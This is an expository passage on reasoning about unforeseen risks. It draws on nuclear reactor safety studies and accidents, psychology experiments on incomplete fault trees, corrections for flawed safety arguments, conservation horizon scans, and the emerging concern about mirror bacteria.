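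The argument does not apply if something besides awareness changes, for example if she expects to take a mind-altering drug or to have an experience that transforms how she forms beliefs. It also does not apply if she cannot assign probabilities to her possible future beliefs. To assign them, she only needs to predict how a discovery would affect her confidence in the possibilities she already knows about, so the argument can still apply even though she cannot describe what she has yet to think of.

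An engineer in 1930 could have allowed for an unimagined danger without knowing anything about ozone. If she had known that new industrial chemicals often turn out to have unforeseen harms, she might have expected her probability for "no serious harm" to fall from 0.90 to about 0.72 on average as people found out more. By Awareness Reflection, she should have lowered it to 0.72 at once and assigned the remaining 0.18 to a catch-all. The principle could not have helped a colleague who was fully unaware, because he expected no discoveries.

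Steele and Stefánsson extend the principle to preferences. If the beachgoer predicts that greater awareness alone would make her prefer to stay at home, she should not prefer the beach now. Otherwise she should be willing to pay to commit herself to going before she becomes more aware, which means paying to act on less information. Paying to commit oneself is not always foolish. A father who remembers the sleepless nights with a baby may have a vasectomy because he expects to want another child once the memory fades. He is protecting a decision made with more information from a later one made with less.

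The same reasoning applies to the policymaker who would approve solar geoengineering on the listed effects alone but still rejects it. She cannot justify rejecting it by saying that she expects to oppose it once she knows about more effects. If she expects that, she should already oppose it, and her reason must be the probability and utility she assigns to the catch-all today.

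## Nuclear reactors: probabilities calculated from an incomplete list

An engineer who calculates the chance of a disaster by adding up the probabilities of the ways it could happen gives a probability of zero to any way she has not thought of. With this number, she appears to be at the precise-probability level, but she may be unaware of some of the disaster's causes. Nuclear engineers have faced this problem since the 1950s, because reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency just by counting them.

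In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In 1972 the Commission began a study that would use the reliability of a reactor's parts to calculate the risk.

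### From a broken pipe to a molten core

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive atoms in it continue to decay. If a pipe in the cooling system breaks, the water escapes as steam, and the fuel will melt unless emergency pumps soon supply more water. A containment building around the reactor can hold most of the radioactivity for a time.

An *event tree* follows such an accident forward from the first failure, branching wherever a safety system may work or fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, that emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and that containment fails early in one in ten core melts.

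| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core stays intact | 0.00099 |
| Fails | Holds for a time | Core melts, smaller release | 0.000009 |
| Fails | Fails early | Core melts, large release | 0.000001 |

The last two rows give a total chance of a core melt of one in 100,000 per year.

A *fault tree* works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and supplies figures such as the one in 100 for emergency cooling. Suppose the system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both depend on one power supply. Cooling fails if the power fails or if both pumps fail. If the power fails 0.75 per cent of the time and each pump independently fails 5 per cent of the time, the chance of losing cooling is about

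0.0075 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.01.

Engineers can therefore estimate the reliability of a system that has never failed from records of ordinary pumps and power supplies. But suppose the tree omits a *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause disables both pumps, and this happens on 2 per cent of the occasions when the reactor needs them. Cooling then fails about 3 per cent of the time, and a core melt is three times as likely as the engineers calculated. Better data on individual pumps would not reveal the mistake.

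### One in 20,000

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) applied these methods to American reactors. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the project, which took three years and cost about $4 million. The team screened thousands of accident paths and estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year with 100 reactors running.

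By these calculations, most core melts would kill nobody in the short term. The worst accident in the study would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, and its probability was about one in a billion per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, an accident killing 1,000 or more people was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many. The team estimated that its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

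The team acknowledged that it could not prove its list was complete, but thought it unlikely that it had missed an accident that would significantly change the overall risk. It had identified every significant source of radioactivity at a plant, and knew that a large release required the fuel to melt. These facts narrow down how an accident can end more than how it can begin, because many different faults can leave the fuel without cooling.

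Operating experience could not confirm the estimate either. American reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true risk had been as high as one in 67 per reactor-year, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of such a record. The estimate of one in 20,000 is about 300 times smaller, so most of the confidence in it had to come from the trees.

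### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and the study a major advance. They could not tell whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low, because the study gave operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the figure, and treated common-cause failures inadequately, which lowered it. They were certain only that the error bands were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a more favourable assessment, found that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, but that its error bands were too narrow by a factor of 13.

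*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes earlier psychology experiments that showed the same pattern. People chose limits that should have contained the true value 98 per cent of the time, but 20 to 50 per cent of the true values fell outside them. In another case, seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did. According to Slovic and colleagues, the *Reactor Safety Study* used the same kind of procedure to set its limits.

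Wider error bands would have allowed for mistakes about the listed accidents, but Lewis and colleagues treated completeness as a separate question. They wrote that nobody can list every accident, so analysts should try to show that the omitted ones add little to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk, and nobody had found one that large in the three years since the study. Some members of the group concluded that unlisted accidents could raise the risk by a small multiple at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

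Three years without a discovery is modest evidence because, as with the dangers of geoengineering, a search is reassuring only if it could have found the danger. The review process had also been weak. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced the findings, it relayed the group's complaint that the study had sometimes ignored or evaded cogent criticism. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Its history of the project also criticises the summary for presenting very low probabilities with more assurance than the data allowed.

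### Three accidents and the list

On 22 March 1975, between the study's draft and its final version, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire disabled all five emergency cooling systems of one reactor, because their cables ran too close together. After five and a half hours, the operators had also lost control of the valves that kept the pressure low. The only remaining source of water was a small pump intended for another purpose. The operators repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

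Of the three accidents, this one comes closest to a *missing pathway*. Lewis and colleagues found that nobody reading the study would have picked out fire as an important cause of accidents. Everyone knew that cables could burn, but the analysts had not given enough weight to the possibility that one fire could disable several supposedly independent systems. The people who wrote the plant's safety requirements had anticipated this danger, since they required the cables to be kept apart, but the plant did not comply.

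The final study added such a fire to its list, but its estimate that the fire had a one-in-300 chance of melting the core was unsound. The last four pressure valves had failed late, when their shared air supply ran out, but part of the calculation treated this as a random event that could easily have happened sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just covered 250 miles on a full tank has roughly a one-in-seven chance of covering 500 on the next.

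On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread the situation and cut back the flow, and about half the core melted. Accidents of this general kind were *listed and ignored*. The *Reactor Safety Study* had concluded that small losses of coolant and human errors contributed substantially to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding.

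The operators' particular mistake is harder to classify. Analysts at the time mostly considered operators who failed to do something necessary, but these operators turned down equipment that was working. Slovic and colleagues blame poor training and control-room design. The accident alone does not refute the one-in-20,000 estimate. At that rate, 100 reactors had about a 2 per cent chance of a core melt in four years. At five times that rate, the chance was about 10 per cent.

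The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan lost its outside power in an earthquake on 11 March 2011. Its diesel generators started, but a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of them within an hour, and three reactors melted down. The plant's defences were designed for a tsunami of no more than about 6 metres. In 2008 its owner, TEPCO, had calculated that one could exceed 15 metres, but it doubted the calculation's assumptions and sought further study before acting. The tsunami was therefore *listed but misjudged*, and waiting for better evidence was a poor choice because the reactors kept running in the meantime. Analysts had also paid little attention to controlling several meltdowns at one site, because they usually studied one reactor at a time.

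### What regulators call completeness uncertainty

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that come from limited knowledge. *Parameter uncertainty* concerns the numbers in an analysis, such as how often a pump fails. *Model uncertainty* concerns how to represent something, such as an operator's behaviour under stress. *Completeness uncertainty* concerns what the analysis leaves out. In an earlier draft of its guidance, the Commission gave two examples of completeness uncertainty, which were phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for including. The unrecognised phenomena are cases of unawareness, and the identified factors may be at the level of mere awareness.

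Where completeness is in doubt, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises decision-makers to consider a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. This makes sense because people can look for signs of an unrecognised danger without quantifying it. Such a programme works best when a danger gives some warning, as a corroding pipe may do by leaking before it breaks, and helps much less if the first sign is the accident itself.

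Monitoring also can't begin until the plant exists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Content of Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Information* (2026) gives staff interim guidance on reviewing the risk assessments in applications to build new reactors. At that stage the applicant has no operating experience with the plant, so protection against unlisted faults has to come from the design. Engineers provide it through *defence in depth*, which means using several layers of protection so that if one fails, another may still work. Extra layers can help against unlisted causes, but only if the same cause doesn't defeat them all.

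### Out of sight, out of mind

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when something important is missing from a fault tree, using a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants were warned that the named branches probably did not cover everything, then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

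Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. Anyone who noticed the omission should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw a shortened one.

| Group shown a shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the shortened tree | What it should have been |
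|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds up the shares that people with the full tree gave to "other" and to the removed branches. It tests consistency and does not depend on how often cars really fail for each reason. The first group of students made only 16 per cent of the adjustment they should have made. A second study repeated the finding and also showed that people with a shortened tree gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore make a whole system look safer, even to someone who has not added up any probabilities.

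Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as other people. Their figures suggest the mechanics did somewhat better than that, making about 41 per cent of the required adjustment to the same tree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still adjusted too little. The mechanics certainly knew about ignition faults, so they erred because they overlooked them, not because they lacked the concept.

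The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in 1994, called *support theory*. They proposed that people judge the probability of a description by how much evidence comes to mind for it, which they called its support, *s*. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A vague description usually brings less to mind than a list of what it covers. "All other problems" therefore has less support than "ignition faults, starter faults, mischief and all other problems", even when both cover the same failures.

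The students' answers show how large the loss can be. In the full tree, the battery, fuel system and engine received 53.3 per cent in total and everything else received 46.8 per cent (the sum exceeds 100 because of rounding). If these percentages are treated as amounts of support, and the three named branches kept theirs in the shortened tree, then support for "other" must have fallen from 46.8 to about 8.7 for it to receive 14 per cent, since 8.7/(8.7 + 53.3) = 0.14. On these assumptions, describing the same causes vaguely removed more than four-fifths of their support.

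Other explanations are possible. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three: that omitted causes do not come easily to mind, that people are unsure which causes belong in which branch, and that they trust the diagram to include the main ones. If trust is part of the explanation, the participants' judgment was partly reasonable, since such diagrams usually do include the important causes. But readers of a safety report have the same reason to trust it, and that trust may lead them to the same error. All this suggests that people's intuitive estimates of a catch-all's probability will tend to be too low.

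### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to correct very small probabilities without listing what might be missing. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only the probability of X if A is true. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

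Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, she thinks the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so making the report's own estimate ten times smaller would hardly change the total.

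Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is an optimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. One analysis of medical research estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many papers with serious errors are never retracted.

The correction matters most for tiny probabilities. It would far exceed the *Reactor Safety Study*'s one-in-a-billion figure for its worst accident, but with the same two assumptions it would raise the core-melt figure of one in 20,000 by only about 2 per cent. If a reader thought the core-melt analysis had a one-in-ten chance of being seriously flawed, and put the risk in that case at one in 1,000 per year, the combined estimate would be 0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000145, or about one in 7,000.

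Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw in an estimate could, in general, just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They say that even if their own argument had a 90 per cent chance of being flawed, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, as an argument about the RHIC particle collider in New York illustrates. Physicists calculated that the collider had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance that something was wrong. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument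 relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Ord and colleagues warn that such arguments can be flawed, and this one was, but Tegmark and Bostrom's correction lowered the limit to below one in a trillion.

"The argument is flawed" works as a catch-all. Like Toby Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks, it doesn't require assigning a utility to an unimagined outcome. The possible flaws vary in how much unawareness they involve. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units, a mistake that a second check could have caught. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion was equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT instead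 of the predicted 4 to 8 million. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old left out heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, so checking his sums would not have revealed the error.

Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments for safety. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This calculation assumes that the arguments are independent, as does the same calculation for the failure of two pumps. Two teams that overlook the same danger may reach the same wrong answer.

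### Searching part by part

Safety engineers also use structured methods to find items for the list. They start from a description of the system and ask the same questions about each part, whereas experts in a horizon scan pool the threats that occur to them.

| Method | Question asked | Omission it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode analysis | How could this component fail, and what would happen next? | An effect of a single failure that nobody had traced |
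| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | What if this flow, pressure or temperature were absent, higher, lower or reversed? | A departure from how the designers meant the process to run |
| STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) | When would it be dangerous to give this command, withhold it, mistime it or stop it too soon? | A harmful decision or interaction, even if no component breaks |
| Study of near misses | What nearly went wrong, and what prevented it? | A pathway that the other methods missed |

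Slovic and colleagues report that the designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Failure mode analysis could have exposed the connection by following each failure to its consequences. It is weaker on combinations of failures because it usually takes them one at a time. In a HAZOP, a team goes through the design with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", which can prompt questions that nobody would otherwise ask. STPA looks for errors like the one at Three Mile Island, where the operators stopped a necessary action too soon.

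All these searches depend on an accurate description of the system and on the team's knowledge. An analyst working from the drawings of Browns Ferry would have seen properly separated cables, although not all the cables in the plant were installed that way. No guide word can lead a team to a chemical reaction that nobody has discovered.

Evidence on which method works best is limited. Nancy Leveson of MIT, who devised STPA, and her colleague John Thomas reported in 2018 that in comparisons, analysts using STPA found everything found with the older methods, and more. In some cases, they said, only the analysts using STPA found the cause of a real accident that they had not been told about. This is a good test because the extra dangers on a longer list may be mostly trivial. But these reports come from the method's developers, and independent trials of this kind would carry more weight.

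Near misses can reveal what the analysts left out, if people can agree on what counts as one. Lewis and colleagues say that a meteorite landing within a hundred yards is a near miss, because it could as easily have landed closer, but a car passing five feet away in the opposite lane is not, because its driver is steering it. They thought it was more useful to learn from what had failed at Browns Ferry than to argue over whether it had been a near miss.

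Lessons from earlier incidents also have to reach the operators of other reactors. In September 1977 a valve of the same type as the one at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the leak in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues about the mistake, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. A year after the Davis-Besse incident, Lewis and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet recognised any precursors of major accidents missing from the *Reactor Safety Study*, except perhaps Browns Ferry.

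## Conservation horizon scans: searching for threats in advance

*Horizon scanning* is a systematic search for threats and opportunities that are "not well recognized within a particular field", as *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* puts it. Engineers can use drawings of a reactor to search it for hazards part by part, but conservationists have no complete plan of what might harm wildlife, so they ask people in many fields what they have noticed. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, has led a yearly scan since 2009.

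The idea of conservation horizon scans came after the environmental harms of biofuels surprised conservationists. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed the possible harms, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon think conservationists could have foreseen the problem if they had been looking for it.

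### How the panel chooses fifteen issues

The scan uses a version of the *Delphi technique*, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Participants judge a question separately, learn something about each other's reasoning and then judge it again. Because they score in private, a senior or forceful member has less influence over the rest. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe the newest scan, in which 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers took part:

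1. Each panellist submitted two to five issues that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. They drew on their own research and consulted about 700 other people.
2. This produced 96 candidates. The organisers removed six about current changes in funding, which were already happening and widely discussed, and merged two pairs of similar issues. That left 88.
3. Each panellist privately gave every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000, based on both its novelty and its potential impact. The organisers converted the scores to ranks.
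4. An issue was too well known if more than 55 per cent of the panel had heard of it, though panellists could argue for an exception. After this and a few other changes, 35 issues remained.
5. Panellists each looked more closely at four or five issues that other people had submitted. At a workshop in September 2025 they debated every issue and scored it again. The 15 with the highest median ranks made the final list.

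Using ranks stops a generous scorer from counting for more than a strict one, and using the median limits the influence of a single enthusiast. If five panellists rank an issue 1st, 28th, 30th, 31st and 33rd, its mean rank is about 25th, but its median rank is 30th. This is useful if the first panellist is wrong, but she may be the only person who understands the danger. Her score alone can't put the issue on the list, so she has to persuade the others during the discussion.

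One issue on the final list came from Lucy Mason, who was not on the panel. Drones in the war in Ukraine often trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which lets their operators control them without a radio signal that the enemy could jam. Each drone typically leaves 5 to 20 kilometres of cable on the ground. *Plastic Pollution from Fibre Optic Drones May Threaten Wildlife for Years* (Moreland, 2025), a post for the Conflict and Environment Observatory in Britain, had described the danger on 22 May. The observatory's director discussed it on American radio in August, in NPR's *Fiber-optic drones are leaving miles of plastic trash along Ukraine's front lines* (2025).

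The panel debated the issue a month later and placed it among the top 15. Sutherland and colleagues write that there may be 2,900 kilometres of abandoned cable for every kilometre of front line, enough to kill birds and mammals and obstruct their movements. They suggest biodegradable cable and a clean-up after the war. The list appeared on 2 December 2025. The following June, Reuters' *Bird nests of fibre-optic cables show war's impact on Ukraine* (2026) described a small nest of cable and grass found near the front line. The nest is evidence that the cable is reaching wildlife, but it does not show how much harm the cable does.

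### How the first scan turned out

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten Years On*, traced all 15 topics from the 2009 scan through the scientific literature and the news. Five appeared to have had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and mobile sensing technology. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. Sutherland and Ockendon mention changes in denitrifying bacteria as a topic that did not grow in importance. *Ten Years On* also covers 12 conservation organisations, whose awareness of and involvement in the topics had in most cases increased since 2009.

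Eleven of the 15 topics had at least moderate effects, a good result, especially for a project with a 2019 budget of £9,000. But counting articles partly measures how much people talk about a topic, and the scan is meant to get people talking. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether listing an issue affected what happened to it.

A warning can also look mistaken because people acted on the danger. The 2016 scan listed unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, where the sea ice was retreating. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans such fishing for at least 16 years. If the fishing never happens, the warning would be a miss in a simple count of dangers that arrived. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that scanning is meant to improve preparedness, not to predict accurately.

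Some successes depend on a generous reading of the original topic. The 2016 scan included "artificial superintelligence", and when Sutherland and colleagues looked back at six topics from that year, they reported that it had developed rapidly. Their evidence is software that identifies species, analyses images and sound recordings, and makes maps. This software has changed conservation work, but it doesn't require anything close to superintelligence.

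### Why omissions are harder to count

Eleven of the panel's 15 warnings came to something, but that figure doesn't measure how many important issues the panel missed. If 20 major issues emerged in conservation over the decade, the panel caught 55 per cent of them, and if 100 emerged, it caught 11 per cent. To estimate the true share, someone would have to list the issues that had become important by 2019 without looking at the scan, then check how many were on it. They would also have to decide which of the missing issues anybody could have known about in 2009. The reviews of the global scan start from the panel's own list, so they can't count the issues the panel missed.

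A South African panel did find an omission of its own. In terms of a decision table, it had a column for an event but had missed one of the event's worst outcomes. Seymour, Tolley and colleagues (2026), in *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, report that their 2020 scan had listed the spillover of animal diseases to humans, just before Covid-19. They had concentrated on how the danger might encourage conservation, and did not foresee that lockdowns would damage ecotourism. The country's tourism sector lost more than 40 per cent of its jobs.

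The overlap between submissions gives another rough clue. The 90 in-scope submissions to the 2026 scan make 4,005 possible pairs, and the organisers found only three similar enough to merge. If the panellists had drawn at random from a pool of equally likely issues, three matches would suggest a pool of about 4,005/3, or 1,335. That estimate could be far too high, because panellists work in different fields and deliberately look for obscure topics. But with so little overlap, a second panel of similar people would probably have produced a largely different list.

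### Unconceived dangers and poorly shared ones

A danger can be unimagined by one group of people and known to another. Moreland knew about the drone cables in early 2025, but most conservationists probably did not. The marine biologist Richard Thompson and his colleagues wrote about microplastics in 2004, five years before the first scan. These dangers were *poorly shared*, meaning that a few people knew of them but the people who needed to know did not. The danger that CFCs posed to the ozone layer in 1950 was *unconceived*, because nobody had thought of it.

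A simple model shows why scans are much better at finding poorly shared dangers. Suppose *k* specialists in the world know of a danger, and each has an independent chance *f* of being among the people the panel consults. The chance of reaching at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If *f* is one in 1,000, the panel has about a 39 per cent chance of hearing about a danger that 500 specialists know of, and a 0.5 per cent chance if only five do. Consulting twice as many people would raise these chances to about 63 and 1 per cent. If nobody knows of the danger, *k* is 0 and the panel has no chance of hearing about it, however many people it consults.

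The rules also define novelty relative to the panel and its field, not the whole world. An issue can stay in the global scan even if 14 of the 26 panellists have heard of it. In South Africa, Seymour and colleagues listed the disruption of "green water", the moisture held in soils and plants that later returns as rain. Scientists had known about it for a couple of decades, but only 47 per cent of the panel were familiar with it.

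The same is true of a scan in biological engineering. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (2020) lists 20 issues chosen with the help of 38 participants, including the regulation of genomic data and increased philanthropic funding. A 2017 scan had listed "platform" technologies for responding to pandemics, and many of the first Covid-19 vaccine candidates came from platforms that scientists had developed for diseases such as influenza and Ebola. The topic was a good choice, but it can't have been new to the scientists who were building the platforms. The article also credits the conservation scans with naming microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing for invasive species about six years before they caught the public's attention, but specialists knew about these topics before the scans named them.

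Panels usually learn of real surprises after someone else has discovered them. The surface of the Southern Ocean had been getting less salty since the 1980s, and models projected that this would continue as Antarctic ice melted. Satellite observations show that the trend reversed in 2015. Sutherland and colleagues included the reversal in the 2026 list, but the measurements came first, as they had with the ozone hole.

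A scan can still produce an idea that hardly anyone has had, if a contributor combines facts from separate fields. The 2026 list also includes the effect of appetite-suppressing drugs on land use. People who take them tend to eat less beef, and beef needs a lot of land, so widespread use might slow the spread of pasture. Nobody has yet documented such a change. This is an opportunity, not a threat, but someone could discover a danger in much the same way Molina and Rowland did, by combining what was known about CFCs and the stratosphere.

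### Widening the search

Asking a wider range of people is the obvious way to hear of more dangers that only a few people know about. Five of the 15 issues in the 2026 list came from people outside the panel. Sutherland and Ockendon say they have struggled to find participants with a good grasp of new technologies, which is worrying because so many new threats come from technology. More than 10 per cent of the people consulted for the 2026 scan came from outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, which is a low minimum for a search meant to cover the whole world.

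Seymour and colleagues think the composition of their group probably influenced which issues it identified. For future scans, they suggest adding representatives of farmers and industry, and people with indigenous and local knowledge.

Computers can read far more than a panel can, but Seymour and colleagues note that an automated search needs carefully chosen keywords, and a new issue may not have any yet. Generative AI does not need keywords in the same way. Contributors turned out to have used it for two candidates in the 2026 scan. The panel gave both extra scrutiny and neither reached the final list, but two candidates are too few to show whether AI would help.

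In a *scenario exercise*, people choose a few uncertain developments, combine them into several possible futures and work out what would follow in each. For the drone cables, they might ask whether other armies will adopt the drones and whether manufacturers will switch to biodegradable cable, which gives four possible futures. Such an exercise could have helped the South African panel in 2020, because tracing governments' reactions to a pandemic month by month might well have led the panel to closed borders and empty safari lodges. But participants build the futures from developments they have already thought of, so the method is better for finding overlooked consequences than overlooked causes.

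Detailed stories can also distort people's judgments of probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. A planner can use scenarios to lengthen a list of dangers, but should be wary of any probabilities based on them.

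The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down reasons for the failure. His *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) cites 1989 research as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at identifying reasons for future outcomes.

The research in question, *Back to the Future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), compared the number and type of reasons people gave when explaining events that were past or future, and certain or uncertain. People gave more reasons, and more of them about specific actions, when they treated the event as certain. Placing it in the past made little difference in itself. The study did not test whether the reasons were correct, so it is not evidence of a 30 per cent improvement in foresight. It does give some support to telling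 a team that its plan definitely failed, instead of asking whether it might fail.

In a later experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticising it did. This may be useful even when nobody names the right danger, because a team that becomes less sure of its plan may begin to suspect that its list of dangers is incomplete, and so move from full to conscious unawareness.

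### From a list to a decision

A scan tells most readers about threats they were unaware of, but not how likely those threats are. The entry on drone cables gives their length and says they may last for centuries, but gives no probability that they will cause any species to decline. Mirror cells are hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules. Sutherland and colleagues describe their risks as "poorly bounded", and it is uncertain whether anyone could even make them.

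The ranking doesn't put the issues at the comparative-probability level, because it doesn't compare their probabilities. Each panellist gives one score for novelty and impact together, so an unlikely threat can outrank a likely one because it is less familiar or would do more damage. Seymour and colleagues present their final ten issues by theme instead of by rank, partly because the scores varied so much between participants that the order was uncertain. A panel could get closer to comparing probabilities by scoring likelihood separately, for outcomes specific enough to check later, such as "fibre-optic drones will be in use in ten conflicts by 2035" rather than "cables harm wildlife".

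Conservation organisations often don't use the results of horizon scans because the issues lie outside their established priorities. *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* proposes that organisations assess each issue together, and that each organisation state in advance what would trigger it to act. For example, a bird charity might decide to pay for a survey of drone cables once they appear in nests. It could decide this without knowing how likely that was, and the trigger would have been met by June 2026.

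## Mirror bacteria: from neglected idea to assessed risk

Chemists pointed out the danger of mirror cells in the journal *Science* in 1992, but hardly anyone examined it for most of the years before 38 scientists published a warning in the same journal. Some of those scientists were still promoting mirror bacteria as a research project in 2019. A year after the warning, the conservation panel included mirror cells in its list for 2026.

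### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Chemists call this handedness *chirality*. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. The two forms of a molecule contain the same atoms but interact differently with other handed molecules. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports, for example, that people can taste left-handed glucose but their bodies cannot use it.

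In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once. Individual mirror molecules exist, and drug developers value them because the body breaks them down slowly. The molecules cannot reproduce, so they are not the main concern.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) explains why a mirror bacterium might be dangerous. Bacteria regularly enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. It detects them partly with receptors that fit their molecules, and these receptors might not fit the mirror versions. Immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins to help start the production of antibodies, but mirror proteins resist cutting.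 Unchecked, mirror bacteria might multiply until they killed their host. They might not need to be adapted to humans to do this, so they could threaten many species at once.

Outside the body, phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and microscopic predators kill ordinary bacteria in large numbers. Phages could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to consume them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species, and they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Treatment might be possible for some patients but not for whole ecosystems.

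### Early remarks and a research goal

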